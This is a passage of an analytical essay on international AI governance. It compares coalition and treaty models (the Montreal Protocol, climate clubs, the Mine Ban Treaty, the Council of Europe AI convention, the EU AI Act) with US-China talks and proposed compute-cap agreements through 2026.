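Barrett concluded from this pattern that few states take part when cooperation could achieve the most, and that nearly all take part only when there is little to gain. A long list of members is therefore weak evidence that an agreement has changed anything.

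The model leaves out differences in size between states and the possibility that some would keep their promises after a partner left, which would make leaving more attractive. It also assumes that each member loses 3.5 by holding back, however many states stay outside. In a race to develop AI, a state that holds back may fall behind each rival that does not. If every outsider added 0.2 to each member's loss, four members would each lose 4.7 and gain 4, so the smallest workable group would be five. Rivalry makes an agreement harder to start, but it gives members a stronger reason to bring in others.

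Going ahead can still work if the group changes the payoffs for outsiders. An outsider in the example ends up 2.5 worse off by joining, which is what it gives up through restraint minus its own share of the benefit. The group can try to close that gap by making it less attractive to stay out or more attractive to join. The Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, did both.

### Trade limits and payments in the Montreal Protocol

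The Montreal Protocol of 1987 restricts chemicals that destroy ozone, mainly the CFCs then common in refrigerators and spray cans. Twenty-four countries and the European Community signed it on the first day. Every UN member now belongs, and the parties have phased out almost all production of the chemicals it first covered.

Barrett gives much of the credit to Article 4, which restricts trade with non-parties. A year after the protocol took effect, its members had to stop importing the chemicals from outsiders. Later, they also had to stop exporting the chemicals to outsiders and importing products that contained CFCs from them. A country that stayed out could therefore expect to lose both customers and suppliers. Outsiders that could show they met the protocol's limits were exempt.

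Cutting off trade with outsiders works poorly for a small club, because its members lose that trade too. Suppose that in the ten-state example each broken trading relationship costs both sides 0.5. In a club of four, each member would gain 0.5 from the agreement but lose 3 in trade with the six outsiders, so the club would collapse. But once eight states belong, a ninth gets 5 by joining and 4 by staying out, and the tenth has an even stronger reason to join.

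The drafters in Montreal dealt with this difficulty through the rule on entry into force. The protocol needed eleven ratifications from countries that together accounted for at least two-thirds of the world's consumption in 1986, so members had to begin cutting off outsiders only once they made up most of the market. Such a threshold gave reluctant states leverage in the previous cases, but here it also made the threat against them believable.

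The threat alone did not win over China and India, which expected to use more refrigerators and objected to paying for a problem that richer countries had caused. The protocol already gave developing countries ten extra years to comply. In 1990 the parties added a fund through which richer members pay the extra cost of switching to other chemicals. It began with $160 million for three years, and the parties promised $80 million more if China and India joined. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992.

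Such payments can make sense under Barrett's numbers. A fifth member loses 2.5 by joining but gives each of the four existing members a benefit of 1. The four could pay it 2.5 and still gain 1.5 in total, though each would prefer the other three to pay.

The protocol also addresses reluctance among states that have already joined. If the parties cannot all agree to phase out a controlled chemical faster, a large majority can vote to do so, and the decision binds the outvoted parties too.

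Conditions for the Montreal Protocol were unusually favourable. A few companies made most of the world's CFCs, and they had substitutes within reach. An American government study found that the United States would gain from cutting CFCs even if it acted alone. American producers already faced limits at home, and Trager and colleagues cite the belief that industry came to support the protocol partly because it wanted foreign producers to face similar limits. A government that limits frontier models has no harmless substitute to offer its companies, because the capability it would restrict is often the one they want to sell. Customs officers can also inspect a shipment of refrigerators more easily than they can trace a model on a foreign server.

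### Nordhaus's tariff club

William Nordhaus, who won the Nobel prize in economics for his work on climate change, proposed using trade penalties to bring countries into an agreement on carbon. Under his plan in *Climate Clubs* (2015), members would adopt a minimum carbon price at home and charge the same percentage tariff on all imports from non-members. He preferred this to a tariff based on the carbon in each product. Such a tariff would be hard to calculate, and it would put little pressure on non-members because only a small part of most countries' emissions comes from making exports.

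He tested the idea in a model of fifteen regions, each of which joins or stays out according to its own economic interest. He varied the carbon price from $12.50 to $100 a tonne and the tariff from zero to 10%. With no tariff, no club was stable if it required deeper emissions cuts than its members would make on their own, much as Barrett's reasoning suggests. With a carbon price of $25, a tariff of a few per cent brought in nearly every region. At $100, even the 10% tariff did not lead to wide participation, because joining would cost many regions more than the loss of trade.

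The penalty therefore has to be larger when a standard requires more of a country. A small tariff might persuade a country to report serious AI accidents, but it is unlikely to make one give up a lead in frontier models if its government thinks its security depends on that lead.

Unlike the trade bans in the ten-state example, Nordhaus's tariff can benefit the countries that impose it. They collect revenue, and outside exporters may cut their prices to keep selling. This makes the threat easier to believe, but the result depends on outsiders not responding with tariffs of their own. Nordhaus recognised that governments would have to change international trade law to allow the penalties and discourage retaliation. No group of countries has yet adopted a uniform tariff of this kind, so its success has been shown only in a model.

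### A ban on landmines without the largest armies

In 1995 and 1996, governments reviewed the rules on anti-personnel mines, which explode when a person steps on or near them, under a UN convention on conventional weapons. Decisions there are made by consensus, and the review tightened the restrictions but did not ban the mines. In October 1996 the Canadian foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, invited governments to return to Ottawa a year later to sign a treaty banning them. The treaty used neither tariffs nor trade bans.

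Supporters wrote the Mine Ban Treaty in Oslo in September 1997, under rules that allowed decisions by a two-thirds vote. The United States took part and asked for an exception for the Korean peninsula and a long delay before the treaty's main obligations applied. The other countries refused, and 122 countries signed in December without the United States. Less than ten months later, the treaty had the forty ratifications it needed to enter into force.

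Members have since destroyed more than 55 million stockpiled mines, and about thirty countries have finished clearing their land. Known deaths and injuries from mines and similar explosives fell from more than 9,000 in 1999 to fewer than 4,000 in 2013. The treaty was not the only cause, because several wars ended in these years and donors also paid for clearance in countries outside it. But the ban seems to have influenced outsiders too. The United States almost entirely stopped using anti-personnel mines after 1991 and halted exports before the treaty existed. It then stayed close to many of the treaty's terms for a long time without joining.

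The United States, Russia, China, India and Pakistan have never joined the Mine Ban Treaty, and their absence mattered more once a large war returned to Europe. Russia has used mines extensively in Ukraine since 2022. In 2024 the United States agreed to supply them to Ukraine, which is a party to the treaty. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland, all of which border Russia or its ally Belarus, then withdrew from the treaty, and their withdrawals took effect between December 2025 and February 2026. Recorded casualties worldwide rose back above 6,000 in 2024.

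The treaty shows that a coalition can change practice, and to some extent reputation, without the largest military powers. Unlike in Barrett's model, though, most of the benefit stays at home. A country that clears mines from its own fields saves its own farmers whatever its neighbours do, so it is less tempted to free ride. Some AI rules would also mainly benefit the country that adopts them, such as a ban on unreliable software in its hospitals. A country that limited the training of frontier models would be more like Finland, which gave up mines and later decided that this was too dangerous while Russia kept them.

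### What the Council of Europe gave up to keep the United States in

The Council of Europe's 2024 convention on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law is the first binding international treaty on AI. It was an early move by a mostly European group, but the negotiators invited reluctant countries into the drafting and changed the text so that those countries could sign it, rather than following the example of the mine ban.

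The drafts of 2022 and early 2023 applied to AI systems that either public bodies or private companies were responsible for. The biggest change came in the draft of July 2023, which no longer covered companies directly. That draft also dropped several specific rights for people affected by AI. Governments negotiated in confidence, so the public record does not show who asked for each change. Hoxtell reconstructs the talks from interviews with participants and press reports.

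According to this account, American officials said from the start that they could accept binding rules only for the public sector's use of AI, including use by companies acting on behalf of public bodies. Congress had not settled on an approach to regulating AI, and the Biden administration did not want a treaty to get ahead of domestic law. Canada, Japan and the United Kingdom supported the American position. The European Commission wanted the treaty to cover companies unless a country exempted them. The Americans wanted it to leave companies out unless a country chose to include them, and they largely got their way.

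Under the final text, each party must "address risks and impacts" from private companies, either by applying the convention's duties to them or by taking "other appropriate measures", and must declare which it has chosen. The Loop's *What the Council of Europe’s new treaty tells us about global AI* calls this a "get-out clause for the private sector". Governments do have wide freedom to decide what counts as addressing the risks, but the phrase is a little strong because they still have a duty to address them. Companies saw little to fear, and Hoxtell notes that their attendance at the full meetings fell considerably after the July 2023 draft appeared.

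The European side gave up little by making this concession, because the EU was preparing its own AI Act, which would bind companies in any case, and many of its governments cared more about attracting countries outside Europe than about a demanding text. Complying with the convention would require little of the EU that it had not already decided to do. Barrett's model gives reason to distrust cooperation that requires so little change.

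American officials wanted the convention to cover AI used for national security, partly because this would make it harder for a government such as China's to join while ignoring human rights. EU members had insisted on keeping national security out of the AI Act and would not let the Commission negotiate on it, so the Americans gave way. The least willing party, which sets the pace under Underdal's law, was therefore the United States on companies and the EU on national security.

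The Council of Europe explains that the treaty does not cover defence, and that parties need not apply it to activities that protect national security. The treaty also excludes research and development, unless testing an AI system could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. Much of the work on a frontier model before release may therefore fall outside the treaty, even in a country that applies it to private companies.

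The United States signed the convention on the first day, 5 September 2024, together with the EU, the United Kingdom and others. Agence Europe's *European Union among first signatories of Council of Europe’s Framework Convention* quoted Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, as writing that "Europe's AI Act is going global". The Council of Europe (2026) announced the EU's ratification on 15 May 2026. On 23 October, Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* listed 21 signatories but only that one ratification. None of the four governments that had pressed for more flexibility on companies had ratified.

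The convention needs four more ratifications to enter into force, and at least three must come from members of the Council of Europe. The EU is not a member, and it acted on behalf of its 27 countries, so these three will probably have to come from the fifteen other members that have signed.

The treaty can take effect without the United States, so American reluctance does not explain this delay. Norway declared when it signed that it would apply the convention's duties to private companies, which is the stricter option, but it has not ratified either. Portfolio's *Aláírni könnyű, betartani már nehezebb* (2026) suggests that the pace is slow because domestic approval takes time and because the convention, once in force, would set up a conference of its parties that could gradually turn its broad wording into firmer expectations. The lawyer Mujib Jimoh, whose analysis Portfolio reports, calls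 the treaty "expressive hard law" because it is binding in form but so far works mainly as a signal. A government gets credit for supporting human rights as soon as it signs.

The mine ban treaty refused the exceptions the United States wanted and still received forty ratifications in under ten months. The AI treaty accepted the main American condition and has received one in over two years. The subjects differ, and the AI treaty may need longer because it would require some countries to write new laws. A stricter text without the United States might also have done little more than repeat the AI Act. But on the evidence so far, the drafters accepted a weaker treaty to gain wider participation, which it has not yet achieved.

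### The EU AI Act as a condition of market access

The AI Act lets the EU regulate foreign companies without the consent of their governments. It took effect in August 2024, with its duties starting in stages, and applies to any provider that places an AI system on the EU market, wherever the provider is based. A developer in California or Shenzhen must follow the rules to sell to the EU's 450 million people.

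Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required providers of new general-purpose models to document them and publish a summary of their training data. Providers of the most capable models must also assess and reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. A model falls into this group by default if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. A separate, much longer set of duties covers "high-risk" uses, such as software that selects job applicants or decides who can borrow money.

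The American government has tried to discourage this. At the Paris summit in February 2025, Vice President JD Vance warned Europe against excessive regulation of AI. That August, President Trump threatened further tariffs on countries whose digital rules he thought discriminated against American companies. He did not single out the AI Act, but the threat showed that the United States could also use access to its market to put pressure on other governments, and the EU exports far more goods to the United States than it imports from there.

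The EU also had trouble carrying out its own law. A company can show that it meets the high-risk duties by following European technical standards, which explain how to do things like test for accuracy or keep records. The Commission asked the European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to write the standards by April 2025, but they missed the deadline. This meant the duties could take effect in August 2026 before companies had an agreed way to show compliance.

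In 2026 the EU adopted the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments. Tanner and colleagues report that it delayed the high-risk duties by 16 months. Those duties now apply from December 2027 for most uses on the high-risk list, and from August 2028 for AI inside products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices. The act's transparency rules still took effect on 2 August 2026.

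European causes could explain the deferral as well as American pressure could. The standards were late, and in July 2025 the heads of more than forty European companies, including Airbus, ASML and the French AI developer Mistral, had asked for a two-year pause. The EU also kept its duties on the most capable general-purpose models. Those duties fall mainly on American companies, so one would expect the EU to have dropped them first if Washington's objections had been decisive. American pressure may still have made the delay easier to accept, and the public evidence is not enough to say firmly how much each contributed.

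As an early mover, the EU could adopt the law without foreign approval and postpone it just as freely. Under a treaty, its partners would at least have had grounds to complain about a delay. Other countries thinking of following the EU had to consider that the law might change before its main duties applied to anyone.

### Certifying countries and cutting off those that fail

Trager and colleagues propose an international system built around market access. A new International AI Organization would set minimum safety standards for civilian AI, with frontier models as the main concern, and check whether each country's laws and regulators meet them. It would certify countries rather than individual companies or projects. National regulators would deal with the companies, so foreign inspectors would have fewer opportunities to learn commercial secrets.

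Certified countries would ban imports of goods whose supply chains contain AI from countries without a certificate. They could also refuse to sell those countries specialised chips and other materials needed for AI. A country that failed certification because its rules were too lax or not enforced would lose "valuable trade relationships", according to GovAI's *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI*.

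The plan borrows from bodies that oversee aviation, shipping and efforts against money laundering. The Financial Action Task Force, which the G7 founded in 1989 to fight money laundering, publishes lists of countries with weak controls. Banks elsewhere become wary of dealing with these countries, and many governments, including some non-members, have changed their laws to get off a list.

Trade penalties often fail because each member would rather let another member impose them. Trager and colleagues propose requiring each country, after a preparation period, to write the trade restrictions into its own law in order to obtain or keep its certificate. A member that quietly went on trading with outsiders could then become an outsider itself. This would reverse the usual coordination problem, because members would have to act together to avoid enforcing the rules.

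This addresses the temptation to be lenient, but if the first few members cut off large outsiders, they may still hurt themselves more than the outsiders, as in the ten-state example. The proposal also depends on governments first agreeing on minimum standards, and it leaves military AI to other arrangements. The paper presents it as one approach among several and notes that developers may one day be able to build dangerous systems with older chips, which would make a ban on selling the newest ones much less effective.

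The import ban would also be hard to police. Inspectors can test a refrigerator for CFCs, but they usually cannot tell from a car door whether an engineer designed it with an uncertified model. Trager and colleagues expect regulators to rely on one another's checks, which works among certified countries but reveals little about factories in other countries. A model's developer could also move its work to a country outside the rules, a risk that depends on how easily AI development can relocate.

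The distribution of AI capability has changed since the proposal appeared. In the 2022 figures it reproduces, the United States accounted for 16 significant machine-learning systems, the United Kingdom for 8 and China for 3. China's share was about one in twelve of all the systems listed. In the more recent count of notable models for 2025, it was about a third. The two lists may not use identical criteria, but a club without China would now leave out far more AI capability than it would have then.

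### When exclusion would hurt a leading state

Exclusion puts pressure on a leading state only if the club controls something that the state cannot easily replace. Foreign customers are the most obvious example. American developers sell subscriptions and computing services around the world, and a joint ban by Europe, Japan, Canada and other rich markets would cost them a lot of money. But members would lose access to many of the best models, and their own companies might fall behind. The ban would be credible only if members had adequate models themselves or were willing to do without the American ones.

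Members would also have to withstand retaliation. In July 2025 the EU accepted a 15% American tariff on most of its exports and suspended the countermeasures it had prepared. EU countries rely on the United States for much of their defence. Governments that avoided a trade war over cars and steel may also be unwilling to start one over the testing of AI models.

Control over supplies may give willing states more leverage, but the United States could limit how they use it. No leading state could quickly replace the chip-printing machines that ASML makes in the Netherlands or the leading-edge chips made in Taiwan, so withholding them would have a severe effect. However, ASML's machines contain American technology, which gives Washington a say over where they go, and Taiwan depends on American support against China.

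The suppliers are moving closer to the United States. Tanner and colleagues describe Pax Silica, an American-led initiative launched in December 2025 to secure supplies of chips, AI and rare earths. By the end of June 2026 its declaration had 24 signatories. The Netherlands, Germany and the EU joined that month, and Taiwan had endorsed the principles separately. The declaration is not binding and does not set safety standards, but it shows that the governments best placed to cut off a leading state's supplies have chosen to cooperate with the United States.

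China is more exposed to a group that includes the United States, though part of the possible penalty is already in place. The United States has restricted exports of advanced chips to China since 2022, so a club could not threaten to withhold those chips. It would need to offer to lift some of the restrictions in return for certified safety rules. Members could also put pressure on China by excluding its cars, phones and machinery because of the AI in them. That would be similar in force to Nordhaus's general tariff, and it would also raise prices for the members' own consumers.

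According to the United Nations panel's figures, a club without China could hold 85% of the computing power, while a club without the United States could hold 25%. The club without China could put the states it excluded at a disadvantage. But it would need the United States, whose government has rejected global governance of AI, so the willing states would have to persuade that government to join before they could go ahead.

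## The view that the United States and China must agree first

Supporters of the third view want the United States and China to agree on the main points before anyone drafts a global text, because a coalition of willing states would need at least one of these two leading AI powers.

### The case for starting with two

The United States and China hold about nine-tenths of the computing power in the largest known AI supercomputers, so a limit that both observed would cover most of the activity from the start. Neither is likely to slow down alone. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, estimate that if only the United States paused, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries stopped and nobody else did, they expect the next developer to catch up in perhaps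 a couple of years. These are rough guesses, but they explain the proposal to start with a deal between the two, which would allow more time to bring in other countries.

Two governments also have fewer positions to reconcile than the 193 members of the United Nations, among whom 18,528 pairs might disagree. But on Tsebelis's theory, the distance between positions matters more than the number of governments. If the United States and China are themselves the furthest apart, excluding the other 191 members would do little to make agreement easier.

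Supporters expect other countries to follow because the two powers could reward those that join and penalize those that refuse. Scher and colleagues mention security guarantees and access to AI infrastructure as rewards, and economic sanctions as a penalty. *Keep the Future Human* (2023) proposes that signatories restrict outsiders' access to the most advanced chips while helping members manage their own AI systems.

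The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, which limits the spread of nuclear weapons, is a precedent for this approach. The United States and the Soviet Union presented identical drafts to a disarmament committee in Geneva in August 1967, and other governments then bargained over the text. About 190 states now belong. But France and China stayed out until 1992, and India, Pakistan and Israel never signed. India and Pakistan later built nuclear weapons, and most observers believe Israel has them too.

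### The record from 2024 to 2026

American and Chinese officials held their first formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. Camp and Bachman (2025), in *Challenges and Opportunities for US-China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance*, call the results modest. The main result came that November, when Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed not to give AI control of nuclear weapons. Their agreement was a political understanding with no means of checking compliance. It also required no change in stated US policy, which already called for human control.

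The next step came almost two years later, in late September 2026, when Donald Trump, back in office, met Xi in Washington. They agreed to create a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for warning each other about incidents. The White House fact sheet, quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), gives the dialogue's purpose as "to exchange views on risks and benefits". According to the fact sheet, a further exchange would follow by November. It uses "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term, to mean AI in general.

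Neither the dialogue nor the channel limits what a developer may build. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, notes that it was unclear which incidents would be serious enough to use the channel, or what each side would tell the other. Without a definition of a serious incident, a government could hide an accident and then claim it did not qualify.

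Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who leads for the United States on relations with China, said in New York on 10 November that the dialogue should guard against shared risks and prevent misunderstandings between the two systems, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He also expected the countries to exchange their best methods for testing advanced models before release. This would be the first agenda item to directly concern the work of AI developers, although exchanging methods does not oblige anyone to use them.

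Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, during a summit of Pacific economies. Xi called on both countries to strengthen communication and coordination against AI safety risks and to keep AI under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). The next day Bessent told CNBC that the two presidents had agreed on human involvement in military decisions. Trump told reporters that he and Xi would create "joint guardrails" on AI. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reports that nobody gave details of what the guardrails would contain, when the two sides would negotiate them or how they would apply.

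### What is in writing

These statements have very different standing:

| Commitment | Where it appears |
|---|---|
| A dialogue and an incident channel | Separate announcements by both governments, September 2026 |
| Exchange of testing methods | Bessent's prepared speech, as something he expected |
| AI should stay under human control | The Chinese account of the Shenzhen meeting, as a call by Xi |
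| Humans must take part in military decisions | Bessent's television interview |
| "Joint guardrails" | Trump's spoken remarks to reporters |

VOA reports that no written statement released after the Shenzhen talks included the agreement on military decisions. The leaders did issue one joint text that day, with President Vladimir Putin of Russia. News' *Trump, Xi agreed humans must stay in charge of AI military decisions* (2026) describes it as a declaration reaffirming that nobody can win a nuclear war and nobody should fight one. A text that also needed Putin's approval was perhaps the wrong place for an understanding between Trump and Xi, so the omission of AI does not prove that Bessent was mistaken. The Chinese account is compatible with his but much more general, and it does not mention the armed forces.

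Bessent's wording also varied within the interview. He first said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes. He then said that "no major military operation" should begin without a person, as The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* quotes him. The first rule would require a human for each target a drone selects. A general could satisfy the second by ordering a thousand drones to take off and letting them make every later decision. A written agreement would have to specify which rule the presidents meant.

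Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, told VOA that unless governments define which decisions humans must make, commanders under wartime pressure could come to depend on AI recommendations. An officer who approves every recommendation within seconds is only formally involved in the decision.

### Treaty drafts led by the two powers

Researchers have drafted agreements much stricter than any the governments have discussed. An early one, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), borrowed from the nuclear and chemical weapons treaties to outline a worldwide moratorium on dangerous AI development. In another draft agreement, Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California give the leading role to the United States and China. They want to stop anyone from building AI that far exceeds human ability until researchers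 know how to control it.

The draft would ban training new models with more than 10²⁴ calculations, a tenth of the EU AI Act's threshold for extra safety duties. Training the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about four times that limit. Developers would need approval and monitoring for training that uses between 10²² and 10²⁴ calculations, but not for anything smaller. People could continue to use existing models.

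Anyone with more than the equivalent of sixteen H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip, would have to keep them in a monitored facility. An H100 can perform roughly 10¹⁵ calculations a second at a precision common in training. If each achieved half that rate, sixteen would take about four years to reach the banned level but only about two weeks to pass the lower threshold. The chip rule would therefore greatly slow a large secret run but do little to hinder a small one.

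A limit on calculations also becomes less effective over time as researchers learn to do more with each one. If better methods halved the number of calculations needed for the same result every year, then after three years a training run at the legal maximum would match one that needs eight times as many calculations today. The draft therefore also restricts research into better training methods. That restriction would be harder to verify, since a few people can do such research without a large data center.

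A council with the two powers as its first members would govern the agreement and could admit others later. Each power could gather its own evidence about the other through intelligence agencies and inspectors with physical access to the chips. Scher and colleagues accept that this could expose sensitive information and that the United States would give up its lead.

Trump spoke against this kind of openness in September. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reports that he said the United States was ahead by at least a year and that "when you're leading, you don't open it up to each other". A limit on training would almost certainly require the two countries to open their data centres, which the channel does not.

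### How a limit would end

A government considering such a limit would want to know how it could withdraw. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) studies this question for a cap on training like the one Scher and colleagues propose. It assumes that China and the members of NATO sign, while a few outside states keep a much smaller but real ability to develop frontier models. It also assumes that no signatory can shut down another's chips, so the main penalty for cheating is a damaged reputation.

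Finke compared the exit terms of earlier agreements on nuclear weapons, biological weapons, warships and the environment. The terms deal mainly with a single state that wants to leave early, and none lists conditions that would end the whole treaty once its purpose was achieved.

He recommends a five-year term, during which a new organisation would propose conditions for raising the limit. These would cover AI systems that escape control, catastrophic misuse and severe disruption of society. The signatories themselves would have to accept the conditions. If they could not agree, they could extend the deal for two years or let it end.

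Unlike the sanctions on Iraq, Finke's limit would lapse unless the signatories agreed to keep it, so the government most eager to resume training would have the advantage. He suggests that if full agreement looked unlikely, a chosen group of signatories could decide whether to keep the limit. But a group that left out the United States or China could do little to make that country accept its decision. Finke also warns that developers who expect a fixed-term limit to expire may spend the last part of the term preparing to expand.

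A signatory could leave earlier by citing extraordinary events and giving four months' notice. Finke bases this figure on a scenario in which an outsider that was far behind obtains enough chips to train at the limit and starts building a data centre. The fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months, so a signatory that gave notice on the first day would be free to exceed the limit just as the outsider's site opened. If the signatory noticed the project two months late, the outsider could train for two months before the signatory could exceed the limit. If construction took twelve months, the shortest time any company plans for a one-gigawatt site, a signatory that gave notice at once would be free eight months before the site opened.

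Four months is a fairly short notice period for withdrawing from a treaty. The 1991 agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union on long-range nuclear weapons required six months' notice, and the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which limited the size of warships, required two years. A shorter period protects signatories against outsiders but gives them less warning when one of their own withdraws. Finke notes that his figure could change if data centres became quicker to build or if the signatories found a reliable way to monitor and restrict outsiders' chips.

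Concern about outsiders can end a bargain between two powers. In the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to restrict their defences against long-range missiles. The United States withdrew in 2002, which ended the treaty. President George W. Bush argued that it hindered protection against "future terrorist or rogue-state missile attacks". Finke would omit the right to withdraw if no outsider had a realistic chance of developing frontier AI. How long a deal between the United States and China lasts may therefore depend on how quickly they bring in everyone else.

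### Two vetoes

An agreement between two states ends if either one leaves, whereas the mine ban treaty continued after five countries left. Either state can also block the agreement by refusing to sign, to update the limits or to admit inspectors, and can use that power to win concessions on other issues. The United States and China have many such issues to bargain over, including tariffs, Taiwan and chips. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the American government restricted Chinese companies' remote access to advanced chips, and two Chinese ministries objected. That dispute did not stop the presidents from meeting and discussing AI.

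Supporters can reply that both countries would have a veto over any worldwide limit on frontier training, whoever wrote the first draft. Approaching them first would show whether a deal was possible before other governments had spent years on a text. This is a good answer for limits on training, but a weaker one for rules that would be useful without both powers, because requiring the two to agree first gives each an unnecessary veto.

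### The other 191 states

A small agreement between the United States and China could also become a reason to avoid a larger one. Stan (2026), in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, quotes Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, as writing that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". The US government had also asked the G20, a group of large economies, to leave AI ungoverned. This is good evidence that Washington did not see the dialogue as a first step towards a global treaty. But Washington would probably have opposed such a treaty even without the dialogue. The UN's talks are still due to resume in May 2027.

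In the Cold War, a modest agreement did not prevent a broader one. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed on a hotline in June 1963. That August, they and the United Kingdom signed a treaty banning nuclear tests everywhere except underground. More than a hundred other countries later joined the treaty. Both agreements followed the Cuban missile crisis, so the hotline may have done little to bring about the treaty.

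States outside the first negotiation would have little say in rules they were later expected to obey. Scher and colleagues want only a few parties to be able to change their agreement, so that it can adapt quickly. They also allow for action to disrupt a dangerous project in a country that refuses to join. Governments that share the concern about safety may still resist rules enforced this way, and some of them control supplies that the United States and China need. *Keep the Future Human* partly meets this objection, because its first round of talks would include every country that makes advanced chips, such as Taiwan and South Korea. Countries such as Brazil and Nigeria would still be left out of that round.

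The nuclear precedent suggests that latecomers can still gain something. Countries without nuclear weapons used the Non-Proliferation Treaty talks to obtain a right to peaceful nuclear technology and a promise that the nuclear powers would negotiate on disarmament. Many of them have complained ever since that the nuclear powers did not keep that promise.

### Whether either government wants a limit

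Neither government has accepted a slowdown. Trump said after the September summit that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes". When Bessent described the understanding on military decisions in November, he said it would not affect the competition for AI supremacy and that American laboratories had to keep their lead. In his published remarks, Xi calls for communication, coordination and human control, none of which requires a company to train a smaller model. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for their proposed agreement does not yet exist.

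Kommersant's *Пятилетний цикл переговоров по безопасности ИИ не принес прогресса* (2026) describes a report published on 10 November by Stanford University's AI100 project, a long-running study of AI's effects on society. The report concluded that rules against AI's risks are possible only if the United States and China cooperate, but it was pessimistic about whether leading countries would keep to any rules, because both powers treat AI as a contest they must win.

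Supporters can point out that Trump's position changed in eight weeks. In September he was reluctant to add guardrails, and in November he announced joint ones, although at the Shenzhen summit he had also promised to oppose anything that would "control or stifle" the technology. The presidents expected to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December. There they could publish a definition of an incident and a deadline for reporting one, which would make the September agreement more useful without slowing either country down.

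## The case the reluctant states make for themselves

The fourth view is that governments should hold back from binding global rules, at least for now. Its main supporters are governments, which resist such rules in different ways. The United States rejects global governance of AI. China asks for global governance but has not offered to slow its own development. Russia wants to keep discussions of military AI in forums where any state can block an agreement.

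They also disagree about how dangerous AI is. At a Security Council debate in September 2025, Kratsios called existential risk (the danger that AI could wipe out humanity or permanently ruin its future) an "ideological fixation", as CSIS notes. At the same debate, Russia's deputy ambassador, Dmitry Polyansky, warned that a race to develop a technology "not yet fully known or controllable" could create existential risks, according to TASS. China had told the Council in 2023 that AI should not become a "runaway horse", as ThePrint's *UN Security Council holds first meeting to address risks of artificial intelligence* reports. The reluctant states make five arguments against stricter rules, mostly about who should make the rules and when.

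### Sovereignty

The United States objected when the General Assembly appointed the UN's scientific panel on AI in February 2026. The UN's *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel* quotes the American representative calling the panel and the policy dialogue a "significant overreach" and urging the UN to focus on peace and security, human rights and humanitarian aid. The news agency AP also quoted her as saying that AI governance "is not a matter for the U.N. to dictate".

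Kratsios gave a fuller version at the Security Council in September 2026. "The American people's representatives will legislate and regulate on the American people's behalf," he said, according to MeriTalk's *White House Brings Trump’s ‘Superintelligence’ Push to UN Security Council*, and he told other governments to do the same for their own people. This is a serious argument about accountability, because voters can remove a legislature that passes a bad law but not an international body, and a treaty is harder to repeal than a statute. People in different countries may also want different things from AI. Kratsios gave this reason in New Delhi that February when he argued that AI governance "must be local," according to IANS's *US rejects global AI governance, pushes sovereign stack at Delhi summit* (2026).

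The argument is weak against the panel that prompted it, which writes scientific assessments and cannot regulate anyone. No treaty that might follow could bind the United States without its consent. The argument is stronger against a future organisation with powers of its own, but a country that regulates only at home still cannot protect its people from a dangerous system built elsewhere. Spain's representative made this point in February when he said that AI creates an interdependence no state can govern alone.

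Some governments think sovereignty requires international rules. At the 2025 debate, Algeria's foreign minister called for safeguards to protect states' control over their data. According to the United Nations transcript, he said Africa has 18% of the world's people but only 1% of its capacity to store and process data. Kratsios's answer to such countries is that they should buy American AI. In New Delhi he called complete self-sufficiency "unrealistic for any country" and promoted a programme that exports American systems. But a country that depends on a foreign supplier also gives up some control. *뉴욕 유엔 총회 첫날...AI 논의가 핵보다 뜨거웠다* (정, 2026) reports that the French president, Emmanuel Macron, told the General Assembly that nobody wants to be a vassal of the great powers. He proposed that countries pool money and computing power to build an advanced open model together.

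Russia appeals to sovereignty to defend decision-making by consensus. In the long-running talks on autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human action, it has argued that consensus balances humanitarian concerns against states' legitimate defence interests. Without consensus, countries that do not have a weapon could vote to ban it without giving anything up. But such a vote could not legally bind Russia to a treaty it had not ratified. Consensus mainly protects Russia from the political pressure that a treaty among other countries might create, and it equally protects any state that simply wants no rule.

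### China's alternative organisation

China does not oppose international oversight of AI within the UN framework, according to The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026). In the Global AI Governance Initiative, which Xi announced in October 2023, China supports UN discussions on an international body for AI. It also asserts that every country, whatever its size or political system, has an equal right to develop and use the technology, and it opposes efforts by exclusive groups to hold others back. The last point evidently refers to American restrictions on chips.

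In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization at a conference in Shanghai, and China suggested the city as the organization's headquarters. Li warned that a few countries and companies might keep AI for themselves, and he offered to share Chinese experience and products, especially with developing countries. Many governments want this kind of help. In the submissions to the UN dialogue, governments were the group that ranked capacity-building first. China also asked the UN panel in February 2026 to treat capacity-building as a "core issue".

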